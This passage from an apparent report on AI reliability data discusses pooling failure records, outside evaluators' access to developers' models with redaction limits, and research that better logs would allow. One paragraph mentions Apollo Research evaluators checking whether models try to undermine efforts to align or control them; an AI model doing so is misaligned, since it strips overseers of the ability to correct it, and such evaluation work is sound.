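OREDA's experience also shows that pooled data need careful averaging. If three companies each ran the same agent on 100,000 tasks and recorded 10, 40 and 4 failures, the combined rate would be 0.18 per 1,000 tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.24 assuming all three share one true rate. Under that assumption, chance would give their individual rates a standard deviation of about 0.04. The actual standard deviation is 0.19, so the companies' true rates differ, and a fourth company's rate could easily fall far outside the interval. OREDA's handbook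 therefore reports the variation between installations as well as the average.

Oil companies compete to sell oil, not pumps, so sharing data on pump failures reveals little that would help a competitor. The closest equivalent in AI would be a pool of banks, hospitals and retailers that use the same agents, rather than the few companies that develop the models. These users have their own logs of failures and exposure, and there are enough of them for anonymisation to work. They would have to share data much faster than oil companies do, because a pump may run for decades while a model may be replaced within months.

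### Giving outside evaluators access

Developers can also let outsiders examine confidential records and publish conclusions instead of the data. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning.

At first, developers had final approval over some publications. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing.

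In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their publications but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

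Anthropic used that right extensively on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide the missing information because it was commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026).

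That assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would treat failure records. But comparing it with the earlier review suggests that deeper access may lead to heavier redaction. Jurkovic and colleagues had relied only on Anthropic's own risk report, which contained less to remove.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will send its full findings to a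 safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can tell the public if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September.

Evaluators with access to a company's logs could publish failure rates without revealing how much customers use its products, but readers might be able to estimate usage from the confidence intervals. For example, if evaluators reported 0.2 failures per 1,000 tool calls with an interval of 0.10 to 0.35, anyone could work out that the figures came from about 12 failures in 60,000 calls. Evaluators could avoid this by counting failures in a random sample of fixed size, such as 100,000 calls.

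### Research that better records would allow

An operator could leave a classifier unchanged and score it every month on 500 newly checked cases from actual use. If its accuracy started at 95% and fell by half a percentage point a month, the operator would detect the decline only about half the time after six months, but almost certainly after a year. Researchers could then use a degradation model to predict when accuracy would fall below a limit such as 90%. With data from many operators, they could find out in which uses AI degrades fastest and how often it needs retraining in each.

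Failure counts and exposure for each version of an AI system would show how much an update typically changes the failure rate. If 10 of 200 past updates had more than doubled it, an assessor could start by assuming a 5% chance that the next similar update would do the same. Assessors who use conservative Bayesian inference need this kind of evidence to justify their starting beliefs.

**Failures that spread among agents.** Pan and colleagues find no field log that records exposure over time together with how agents are connected, how well they hand over work, who checks it and what engineers repair. Such a log would let researchers estimate α, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If α is below 1 and stays the same at every stage, one original failure leads to

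1 / (1 − α)

failures in total, including itself. That is 5 failures if α is 0.8 and 10 if it is 0.9, so a check that lowers α only slightly could prevent half of all failures. Researchers could also compare agents that work in a chain with agents that report to one coordinator.

To learn how well tests predict failures in real use, researchers need the failure rates in both for the same version of a system. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project at OpenAI that could provide an early example. Its six evaluators will examine whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, both in tests and when OpenAI's staff use them for work. If Apollo Research can publish both failure rates, along with the amount of testing and use they cover, others could compare them, although customers may use the models differently from OpenAI's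 staff.

Comparing test and field failure rates for one agent would not be enough to predict other agents' field rates from their test results. With both rates for 20 agents, researchers could check whether the ratio between them is stable. If agents consistently failed about a tenth as often in use as in a test, developers could use that ratio to predict the field rate of a similar new agent. If the ratio varied from a hundredth to a half, they would still have to measure each agent's failure rate in use.
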